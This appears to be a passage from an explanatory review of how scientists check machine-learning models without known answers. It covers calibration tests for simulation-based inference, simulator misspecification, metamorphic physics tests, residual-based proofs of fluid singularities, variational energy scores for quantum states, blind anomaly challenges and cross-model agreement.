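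With infinitely many simulations, posterior samples and reference points, TARP is a stronger test than ranking. Lemos and colleagues show that in this limit, the network's posterior must be exactly correct if the coverage is right at every level and for every way of choosing the reference points, including ways that depend on the data. Their proof assumes that the posteriors are continuous and that the network gives some probability to every value the true posterior allows.

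TARP worked well in a fairly demanding trial. The team simulated images of distant galaxies, each distorted by the gravity of a nearer one, and reconstructed each original galaxy as 256 pixel values. With 500 simulations, TARP distinguished an exact reconstruction method from a subtly biased one.

### Two ways to pass and still be wrong

Suppose a network returns the prior for every star, whatever the telescope reading. Its 90% range is always 0 ± 1.64, and 90% of stars have true values in that range. The network therefore has perfect coverage at every level and uniform ranks, even though it uses no information from the readings.

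Modrák and colleagues found that testers can catch this by ranking a quantity that combines the parameter with the data, such as the likelihood, instead of the parameter alone. In their experiment, a method that returned the prior failed this test after a handful of simulations. A method that ignored one of three data points took about 20 simulations to catch. When a method ignored one of 20 data points, ranking the likelihood of all the data revealed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. Users of simulation-based inference usually can't calculate the likelihood, but they can try other combinations of parameter and data.

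TARP can also detect a network that returns the prior, but only if the reference points depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues found that such a network passed when they chose the points without regard to the data, but failed when they placed them near the first observation. The widely used software package sbi draws reference points uniformly over the parameter range by default, so a user has to change this setting to detect the problem.

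A network can also pass because its errors cancel. Suppose its 90% ranges contain the true value for 100% of bright stars and 80% of faint ones. If half the stars are bright, the average is 90%. But the risk that the range for a faint star misses the true value is 20%, twice the stated 10%.

The tester could check bright and faint stars separately. But each group then has fewer simulations, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fail by chance. The tester must also think of the right groups, as when breaking down benchmark scores by tissue or enzyme type.

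### Testing near the real observation

A scientist with real data mainly needs the network to work on similar data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ranking test for this purpose. The tester draws parameters from the posterior for the real observation instead of from the prior, and simulates a new dataset from each draw. The network then infers the parameters from the real and simulated data together, and the tester ranks the drawn values as before.

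The posterior must be based on both datasets, because the drawn parameters already reflect the real observation. A posterior based on the new data alone would be wrong for them even if the method were perfect. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case in which this happens.

In one case study, Säilynoja and colleagues used a standard statistical model with 50 groups of five observations. The inference method failed only for a small region of parameter values. The ordinary test missed this failure even with many simulations, but the new test detected it. In a second study, on predators and prey, the ordinary test showed errors that disappeared once the method had the observed data. A third study applied the new test to a neural network used for a neuroscience model, which took hardly any extra computing.

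*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) extends the idea to parameters from a wider neighbourhood of the observed posterior. Because the exact posterior is unavailable, the method builds this neighbourhood from an approximate one. If the approximation is far from the truth, the test could use parameters from the wrong region.

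Another local test trains a classifier to tell whether the parameters paired with simulated data are the true ones or samples from the network's posterior. If the posterior is right, the classifier can do no better than guess. The tester then examines the classifier's output at the real observation. The software package *GenSBI* (2026) includes this test because ordinary calibration and TARP "cannot guarantee correctness at any specific observation".

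Many studies still rely on tests that check calibration only on average. For example, *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) concludes that its network "passes the TARP test and is thus well calibrated".

### A test case from the early universe

Researchers were first concerned that these networks were overconfident, meaning that their posteriors were too narrow. Hermans and colleagues warned of this in 2021 in *Averting a crisis in simulation-based inference*, and other researchers then developed training methods that penalise overconfidence. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a new network on ten standard problems, with 1,000 simulated cases each. The network's coverage was close to the stated level on eight problems, slightly too low on one and clearly too low on the other.

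Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, found nearly the opposite problem. They studied how to measure *primordial non-Gaussianity*, a departure from the simple bell-curve randomness of the first ripples in the universe. In the form they considered, the gravitational potential of the early universe is

Φ = φ + f_NL (φ² − average of φ²),

where φ is a random field that follows a bell curve and f_NL is the number to be inferred. The simplest theories of the early universe predict almost no departure. The Planck satellite, which measured the oldest light in the universe, found f_NL = −0.9 ± 5.1.

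The team used simulated maps of the dense clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. They reduced each map to up to three sets of numbers:

- The power spectrum has 7 numbers, one for each band of scales.
- The bispectrum (62 numbers) records how waves of three different lengths or directions are related.
- The wavelet scattering transform (41 numbers) comes from filtering the map repeatedly at different scales.

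The network was trained on 800 simulations and validated on another 200, with values of f_NL between −300 and 300. It learned to classify whether a set of data x came from a simulation with a given value of f_NL. In the simplest version of this method, if d is the probability the classifier gives to a match, then d/(1 − d) estimates p(x | f_NL)/p(x). Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior.

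The networks passed both simulation-based calibration and TARP. Simulation-based calibration checks whether ranks are uniform, and the team had tried 300 combinations of training settings for each network in the main set and kept the one with the most uniform ranks. Passing that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for those networks. But a second set, tuned as usual on the training loss, also passed.

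Alokda and colleagues then ran the networks on 1,000 new simulations, all with f_NL = 0. For comparison, they used a traditional method that assumes the measured numbers scatter around their predicted values in a bell curve. On average, the two methods gave similar central estimates, close to the true value.

The clearest failure appeared when the team combined statistics. Adding the bispectrum to the power spectrum gives more information, so it should usually narrow the posterior, although an unlucky dataset can widen it. The team counted how often the combined posterior was at least as narrow as the narrowest one from a single statistic:

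| Statistics combined | Traditional method | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 84.3% | 6.7% |
| All three | 89.3% | 48.0% |

The networks tuned on the training loss reached only 19.8% for the first combination. So in most cases, a cosmologist would have got a more precise answer by giving the network less data.

The team tested several explanations for the excess width. The combined posteriors were too wide even compared with the traditional method's results for single statistics, which counts against a referee's suggestion that the network had done unusually well on single statistics and left little room for improvement. The amount of data doesn't explain the excess width either, since the network did better with all three statistics, which contain more numbers. A shortage of simulations also seems unlikely, because results for the longest set of data had stabilised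 by about 600 simulations.

They also measured coverage at the fixed true value:

| Data | Traditional, 68% range | Network, 68% range | Traditional, 95% range | Network, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 71% | 58% | 97% | 93% |
| Bispectrum | 72% | 60% | 99% | 95% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 71% | 62% | 97% | 96% |
| Wavelet scattering | 70% | 59% | 97% | 91% |
| All three | 73% | 60% | 98% | 91% |

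As the example with stars shows, the 68% ranges from a correct posterior need not contain the truth 68% of the time when the true value is held fixed. Alokda and colleagues therefore use these figures only to compare the two methods. For every set of data, the network's 68% ranges missed the truth more often than the traditional ones.

Alokda and colleagues call the combined posteriors underconfident because they are wider than the traditional method's. But the wider ranges contained the truth less often, so the network's estimates must have been less accurate. The network may have failed to use some of the information in the data. Modrák and colleagues prove that a posterior will pass the ranking test on the parameters if it is correct for part of the data and ignores the rest. This would explain how the networks passed, although Alokda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

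The study tests only one parameter at one true value. The traditional method is also an imperfect reference, because its bell-curve assumption passed all six of the team's checks for the power spectrum but only one for the power spectrum and bispectrum together. The loss of precision still appears without that reference, when the network's combined posteriors are compared with its own posteriors for single statistics. For the power spectrum alone, three kinds of network all passed the calibration tests, yet their posterior widths typically differed by up to 10–25%.

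### When the simulator is wrong

All the tests so far use data from the simulator. If the simulator differs from nature, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*, a network can pass them all and still be wrong about the real world. Modrák and colleagues say that simulation-based calibration can't reveal such a difference.

In the example with stars, suppose the real instrument adds 3 to every reading and the simulator leaves this out. The results of tests on simulated stars don't change. But the estimates for real stars are too high by 1.5, about two posterior standard deviations, and the 90% ranges contain the truth only 32% of the time. The network that learned cosmology from one gravity program and failed on another had this kind of problem.

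*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes three cases. The simulator may be unable to represent the real mechanism, the prior may give little weight to the parameter values that fit the data, or the observation may lie outside the range of the simulations. For example, a coastal flood simulator calibrated on past storms may underrepresent extreme winds.

Observations outside the simulated range are a particular problem for neural networks, which have no training examples there. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) contrasts networks with conventional methods that use the likelihood directly. When the model is wrong, a conventional method with enough data finds the parameter values that bring the model as close as possible to reality, so its answer is wrong but interpretable. A network's answer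 may have no clear meaning.

Even with conventional methods, more data can increase confidence in a wrong answer. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that when the model is misspecified, the ordinary posterior keeps narrowing around a single "least bad" value as data are added.

### Comparing simulations with the real data

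A *posterior predictive check* can sometimes detect a wrong simulator. The scientist draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator with each, and compares the simulated data with the real observation. If they look different, something is wrong. In *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) recommend this as a first check, alongside calibration tests. They note that almost all available tests can expose a bad posterior but can't prove that a posterior is right.

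Säilynoja and colleagues warn that the check can be too lenient, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose a star with a true value of 0 gives a reading of 3 because of the faulty instrument. Before fitting, the simulator predicts readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so 3 is 2.1 standard deviations away. After fitting, the posterior mean is 1.5, and new simulated readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.22. The real reading is then only 1.2 standard deviations away, so the check would not flag the fault.

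More data make the error easier to detect. Averaged over 100 such stars, the real readings would exceed the simulated ones by about 1.5, with an uncertainty of only about 0.1. The scientist would then know that the model was wrong, but not whether the instrument had an offset or the stars really had higher values than the prior allowed.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* turns the comparison into a formal test. It fits the ordinary posterior and a second one designed to predict well, which stays wide when the model is wrong. A large difference between their predictions suggests that the model is wrong. The tester decides what counts as large by generating artificial datasets from the fitted model and repeating the analysis on each. In simple regression problems, the two sets of predictions differed when the model was wrong. Repeating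 the analysis was practical for these problems but not for a study that mapped the Earth's interior from seismic waves.

### Correcting a posterior

When a calibration test fails, scientists can sometimes adjust the posterior instead of training a new network. Cai and colleagues simulate many cases and calculate for each

z = (true value − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation.

If the posteriors have the right width, z has a standard deviation of 1. If its standard deviation is 3, the posteriors are three times too narrow and are corrected by making them three times wider. The team tested this on a posterior they had deliberately narrowed by a factor of three. The method estimated a factor of 3.08, and the corrected 90% ranges contained the true value 90.9% of the time.

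Scaling every range by the same factor can't fix errors that cancel out across cases. Suppose ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time do so for 100% of bright stars and 80% of faint ones. If the two groups are equally large, the overall coverage is already 90%, so a method that corrects only overall coverage will leave the ranges unchanged. *CP4SBI* (2025) uses corrections that depend on the data. In its experiments, it trains the network on 80% of a budget of 10,000 simulations and keeps the rest for calibration. It measures how low a probability the network assigned to the true parameters in the held-back cases, then sets a cut-off intended to include the truth 90% of the time.

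Both methods assume that the simulator is right. To allow for a suspected fault, scientists can add it to the simulator as a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that affects the data but isn't of interest. If the training simulations include instrument offsets with a standard deviation of 3, the correct posterior for a single star widens from 0.71 to 0.95. This is barely narrower than the prior, because such an instrument provides little information about one star. Dax and colleagues point out that some faults are hard to describe this way, and that many nuisance parameters make the networks more complex and harder to train.

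*MA-SBI* (2026) tries to correct the observation itself. It uses side information about which fault is present, such as text, to shift the real data into the range of the simulations before giving them to the trained network. It needs no true parameter values, but it does require the side information.

*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* states that no current method fully solves the problem of a simulator with the wrong structure. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) states that few methods turn better predictions of the data into better estimates of the parameters. A model that adds 3 to every reading and one that adds 3 to every star's true value would predict the readings equally well but give different values for the stars.

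## What can physical laws, planted signals and disagreement between models reveal?

When the correct answer is unknown, scientists can look for errors by running calibration tests on simulated data. They can also check whether a network's output obeys a physical law, hide a signal in the data to see whether the network finds it, or compare several models with each other.

### Relations that must hold

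Software testers use the term *oracle problem* when they have no correct answer to compare a program's output with. One response is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether the output responds as it should to a change in the input. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 140 degrees.

In general, the tester chooses a change T to the input and a step P that converts the new output back. A correct network f satisfies

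P(f(T(x))) = f(x).

Physics supplies many such relations. For a network that predicts the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, they include:

- Rotating the molecule leaves the energy the same and rotates every force by the same angle.
- Entering the distances in nanometres instead of ångströms leaves the energy the same. This tests the whole program, including the code that converts the units.
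- Moving an atom around a closed loop, with the others held still, takes no net work, because energy is conserved.

*SAIBench* (Li and Zhan, 2023) explains that chemists traditionally calculate the force on an atom from the slope of the energy, which guarantees the third relation. A network that predicts forces directly has no such guarantee. Suppose the true force on an atom is zero, but the network predicts 0.001 × (−y, x) at the position (x, y). If the atom moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, this force always pushes it forwards, so each lap adds 2π × 0.001 ≈ 0.006 units of energy. The error in the force is only 0.001 at each point on the circle, but after 1,000 laps the atom has gained about 6.3 units of energy when it should have gained none.

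A network that always predicts twice the correct energy and force would pass all three tests, and a network that always predicts the same energy and zero force would pass them too.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested neural networks with 13 relations. The networks estimate how much each generator on an electricity grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Some relations change only how the data describe the grid, for instance by renumbering its junctions. Others replace a component with an electrically equivalent set, such as one large generator with two smaller ones. In both cases, the network's answer should stay the same once the tester has converted it back.

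Of the 17 configurations tested, two were trained networks that anyone can download and 15 were designs with random, untrained weights. The configurations failed about nine of the 13 relations on average, and all of them failed the same six. The tolerance was strict, at one millionth of a standard unit, but every configuration still failed at least four relations when the tolerance was 1,000 times looser.

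The tests also showed that renumbering the junctions changed the answers of GridSFM-Open, one of the trained networks. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair traced this to an indexing error and three unreliable ways of calculating inputs in the code that prepares its data. When they replaced the affected values with correctly matched ones in one test case, the discrepancy fell from 30.5 to 0.00005 on their scale. They have not yet tested a repaired network. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have isolated this fault, because they use only one numbering of each grid.

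However, consistency was a poor guide to quality. The trained networks were usually less consistent than untrained copies of themselves, because an untrained network can give nearly the same output for every input. In a separate experiment, the team trained four models on transformed grids. The typical inconsistency fell in all four, but every prediction the team evaluated still violated the grid's physical constraints.

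### Checking that a relation applies

A relation can also fail because the tester has applied it where it doesn't hold. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, studied this problem with a network that predicted fluid flow past a cylinder with a typical one-step error of about 2%.

If the channel is symmetric, turning the input upside down should turn the predicted flow upside down. In the real test case, the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre, which breaks the symmetry, so the team built symmetric meshes with no cylinder. On these meshes, the flow predicted for the reflected input differed from the reflection of the original prediction by 110% of the size of the flow. Six trained versions of the network failed on all three inputs tried, and so did a network of a different design. Because the symmetric meshes were unlike the training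 data, the test shows that the networks had not learned the symmetry in general, but not how large their errors would be in normal use.

Conservation of mass was harder to test. As much fluid should leave each small region as enters it, but on this coarse mesh even the reference simulation appeared to create and destroy some fluid. Li and colleagues therefore could not set a meaningful pass mark, and checked only that the network was not much worse than the simulation. For air moving fast past a wing, they rejected this version of the rule because air can be compressed.

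Ten faults were planted in the software to find out which tests catch which mistakes. Renumbering the mesh points caught none of them. The mass test responded to faults in the boundary conditions and data scaling, and the mirror test responded to faults in the physical inputs and the connections between points.

### From a small residual to a small error

When scientists know the equation a network should solve, they can also judge its answer by the residual. For a linear equation Ax = b and a proposed answer x̂, the residual is r = b − Ax̂. Since b = Ax, this equals A(x − x̂), so the error is x − x̂ = A⁻¹r. It follows that

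‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖r‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the most that the inverse of A can stretch any vector. A small residual guarantees a small error only if this stretch is not too large.

Take A = diag(1, 0.0001), which stands for the two equations x₁ = b₁ and 0.0001 x₂ = b₂. If b = (1, 0.0001), the solution is (1, 1). Two wrong answers can have the same residual and very different errors:

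| Proposed answer | Size of residual | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9999, 1) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0001 | 1 |

Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is 10,000, so the formula correctly allows an error of up to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The equations hardly depend on x₂, just as some scans hardly depend on a small cyst. If the 0.0001 in A were zero, the feasible set would include every possible value of x₂.

For nonlinear equations, a small residual doesn't even show that a solution exists. The equation x² + 0.000001 = 0 has no real solution, yet x = 0 gives a residual of only one millionth.

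Mathematicians can rule this out if they also know how fast the equation's left side changes with x. Take x² = 2 and the guess 1.4, which gives 1.96 and a residual of 0.04. To the right of 1.4, the slope of x² is at least 2.8, so x² must reach 2 within 0.04/2.8 ≈ 0.0143 of the guess. A solution therefore exists between 1.4 and 1.4143.

A *computer-assisted proof* uses the same kind of argument for much harder equations. It needs bounds on the residual everywhere, on the inverse of the linearised equation, and on the nonlinear effects that linearisation leaves out. The software uses *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so that rounding can't invalidate the result. Training a physics-informed network provides none of these guarantees, because its loss is computed only at sampled points.

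### The search for fluid singularities

Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, where a quantity such as the steepness of the velocity becomes infinite in finite time. An ordinary simulation fails as the numbers grow, so researchers usually rescale the solution, zooming in at the same rate as the singularity forms. The review *Singularity Formation* (2026) gives the simple example du/dt = u², which has the solution u = 1/(T − t). This becomes infinite at time T, but the rescaled solution, (T − t)u, is always 1. In a fluid, the rescaled solution is a fixed profile in space that must satisfy its own equation.

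In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) trained physics-informed networks to find such profiles for unstable singularities, which form only if the starting state is exactly right. A simulation that steps through time drifts away from these singularities, but a network can search for the profile directly.

The team built known symmetries into the networks and used a high-precision training method. For the most accurate solutions, they trained a second network to correct the error left by the first. They then measured the largest residual on a dense grid, instead of the average:

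| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos, a one-dimensional model of a fluid | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| Same | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through porous material | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, closely related to the Euler equations with a wall | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

An earlier network for the Boussinesq equations had reduced the residual only to about 10⁻³. A residual of 10⁻¹³ is close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues say that computer-assisted proofs currently require this accuracy. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), extended the work on unstable solutions with steep gradients.

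Besides checking the residual, Wang and colleagues calculated how small disturbances to each profile would grow. As expected, the first unstable solution had one direction in which disturbances grow, the second had two, and so on. They treated a fourth unstable Boussinesq solution as only a candidate, because they could not determine its rate of blow-up reliably.

### From network solutions to proofs

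In 2025, Wang and colleagues said that a proof based on the first unstable solution of the one-dimensional model was in preparation. According to *Singularity Formation*, an existing computer-assisted proof for the Boussinesq equations and the Euler equations with a wall started from a profile computed conventionally, by stepping the rescaled equations through time, rather than with a neural network.

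Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster completed the first part of such a proof for a wave on deep water in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (November 2026). They used a network to find the wave's shape and speed. They then converted the shape to a sum of cosines, refined it with a conventional method, and used interval arithmetic to bound the residual. The residual is below 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere, including between the grid points. The proof checker Lean confirmed the reasoning from the computed bounds to this result, but did not repeat the interval calculations.

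Shavit and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove that an exact wave exists nearby, because they still lack the bound on the inverse. The example x² + 0.000001 = 0 shows that this bound is essential.

The same gap remains in a more ambitious case. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a network to find a candidate singularity for the Euler equations in unbounded space, with no wall and no outside force. They certified that its largest residual is of order 10⁻³, far larger than for the water wave. They also had to add constraints to stop the network from settling on trivial solutions, a problem that also affects networks trained on the convection equation. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising, but noted that its stability had not yet been rigorously demonstrated and that doing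 so might take enormous effort.

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, have since proved that a smooth flow in a periodic box can blow up with no outside force. Their proof doesn't use a profile found by a network. They added waves of higher and higher frequency, each amplified by the one before, to build a sequence of approximate solutions whose residuals shrink to zero. Because a small residual alone doesn't prove that an exact solution exists, they also proved that the sequence converges to one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI had already shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, can blow up too.

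Networks may not be necessary even for finding the profiles. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos, 2026) minimised the residual in a similar way but represented the solution with polynomials. It reached about 10⁻¹⁴ on a simple test equation with a known solution, and about 10⁻⁸ in part of the domain for the Boussinesq equations. The polynomial method has far fewer unknowns than a network, so it takes much less computing. Its coefficients also show where the solution needs finer resolution.

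### Energies that can only be too high

Quantum physics offers a check that ranks answers without knowing the right one. Every quantum system has a *ground state*, the state with the lowest possible energy E₀. Finding it exactly becomes impractical for many interacting particles, so physicists train networks to represent an approximate one. Any such trial state is a combination of the exact energy states. If p₀, p₁ and so on are their shares, which add up to 1, the average energy is

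E = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … ≥ E₀.

No trial state can have an average energy below the ground-state energy E₀, a rule physicists call the *variational principle*. So if two networks give different energies, the lower one is closer to E₀, but the comparison doesn't show how close.

The spread of the energy helps with that. A state with exactly one energy has no spread, so its variance is zero. In *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems* (2023), Wu and colleagues combined the energy and its variance into the *V-score*:

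V = N × Var(E) / (E − E∞)².

N is the number of degrees of freedom, such as the number of particles, and E∞ is a reference energy that makes the score independent of where physicists place the zero of energy. For some standard models of magnets, E∞ is zero.

A trial state with only two ingredients shows why the score should follow the true error. Suppose it contains a share p of a state whose energy is higher than E₀ by Δ. The energy is then too high by pΔ, and the variance is p(1 − p)Δ². If p is small and E∞ is zero, the V-score is about

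(relative energy error) × NΔ/|E₀|.

If Δ is close to the energy per particle, |E₀|/N, the V-score is roughly equal to the relative error. In other cases it can be badly misleading. The following figures are for an invented system with N = 100, E₀ = −100 and E∞ = 0:

| Trial state | Relative energy error | V-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of a state 1 unit higher | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 50% of a state 0.001 units higher | 0.000005 | 0.0000000025 |
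| 100% of a state 1 unit higher | 0.01 | 0 |

The second state has an excellent score although half of it is wrong. The third is entirely wrong and has a perfect score, because it is an exact energy state but not the lowest one.

In practice, the score has tracked energy errors well. According to the review *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that the score is roughly proportional to the true relative error. Researchers can check this only for systems whose ground-state energy they can calculate another way. *Hybrid between biologically and quantum-inspired many-body states* (2025) also reports a very good correlation between the score and accuracy for a model of a magnet on a 10 × 10 grid.

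But according to the same study, a model can get the energy accurate and still get the physics very wrong. Energy depends mostly on how neighbouring particles are arranged, while order over long distances changes it very little. Predicting the magnet's phase correctly typically required relative energy errors below 0.001.

Sampling can also distort the score. Physicists estimate the energy from randomly drawn arrangements of the particles, drawing each arrangement with the probability that the network's state gives it. Suppose the state consists of a single arrangement, *a*, but the laws of the system allow *a* to change into another arrangement, *b*. The true variance is above zero, but the software only draws *a*, finds the same energy every time, and reports a variance of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States* (2026) points out that this bias remains even with unlimited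 samples. The review also warns that a sampler can get stuck and make a poor state look accurate, and recommends repeating the final calculation with new, independent samplers.

### Planted signals and blind challenges

Testers can also add a known signal to real data. Suppose an astronomer pastes 200 artificial supernovae into real telescope images, and a network finds 180 of them. The network therefore detects about 90% of such supernovae, with a statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points. Because the images are real, the test includes camera faults and crowded regions that a simulator might leave out. But the result applies only to supernovae that look like the artificial ones, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

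In a *blind challenge*, organisers hide signals and keep the answers secret, so participants can't adjust their methods until they get the expected result. The LHC Olympics gave physicists three sets of simulated collisions, called black boxes, and asked whether each contained a new particle. Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, summarise the results:

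| Black box | Hidden content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new particle | A few methods found it |
| 2 | Known physics only | Several methods reported a heavy new particle |
| 3 | A new signal | No method found it |

The second box is the most instructive, because a challenge in which every dataset contained a signal would not have exposed the false discoveries.

Aarrestad and colleagues organised a larger challenge with more than a billion simulated collisions. Participants trained their algorithms only on known physics, and the algorithms then scored how unusual each collision looked. The labels for one dataset are secret, so testing a new algorithm on it requires asking the organisers. The simulation left out the overlap between collisions that happen at nearly the same time, and the challenge did not study how detector faults affect the scores. An algorithm could therefore do well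 on the secret data and still flag many ordinary faults in a real experiment.

Secret labels are less useful if participants can submit many times. Suppose 100 equally good methods each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the organisers test them on 1,000 hidden cases. Chance moves each score by about one percentage point, so the best of the 100 will probably score above 92%. Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*, guard against this with two hidden datasets. Participants can see their scores on one during the competition. The organisers use the other only once, to choose the winner.

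In three tasks, Campolongo and colleagues asked participants to find unusual gravitational waves, hybrid butterflies and abnormal rises in sea level. The correct answers for the butterflies came from DNA, and those for sea level came from local water-level sensors. Participants had neither source, only photographs of the butterflies and satellite images of the sea. The butterfly and sea-level answers don't depend on a simulator, but for gravitational waves the organisers had to simulate signals of kinds that nobody has observed.

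Other challenges, such as the FAIR Universe competition on maps of matter, hide faults rather than signals in the data, but only faults that the organisers have anticipated.

### When models agree

The easiest check is to run a second model and see whether it gives the same answer. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the first is wrong in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases and only the second in another 9%, so they disagree on 18% of cases. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree.

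| Both models wrong | They disagree | Chance of an error when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases (independent errors) | 18% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | 10% |

When two models choose between the same two possible answers and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of cases, their average error rate must be at least 9%, and a tester can work this out without knowing any correct answers. However often the models agree, their error rate could still be high, because both may give the same wrong answer.

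Disagreement between models has exposed problems that other tests missed. The three kinds of network for studying the early universe passed their calibration tests but gave posteriors of different widths, so at least some of them gave the wrong uncertainty.

There is also plenty of evidence that scientific models share errors. All four co-folding models still placed ATP in the same disrupted binding pocket, and the three deterministic weather networks tended to err on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because all three were trained on the same reanalysis. In the LHC Olympics, several methods reported a new particle in a dataset that had none, so a physicist who relied on their agreement might have been more confident in a false discovery.

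The power-grid tests suggest that some shared faults come from the design of the software rather than the training data, since even untrained networks failed the same six relations. Networks that fail the same relation can still give different wrong answers, so comparing them might have revealed some of their errors. None of these examples shows how often scientific models in general are wrong together.

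A comparison is more informative when the two methods have less in common. Training the same network again from a different random start can reveal errors caused by chance, but not those caused by the data or the design. For example, all six versions of the fluid network failed the mirror test. For the same reason, the polynomial method of Yang and colleagues should be a better check on a singularity found by a network than a second network, although a mistake in the equations would affect both methods.
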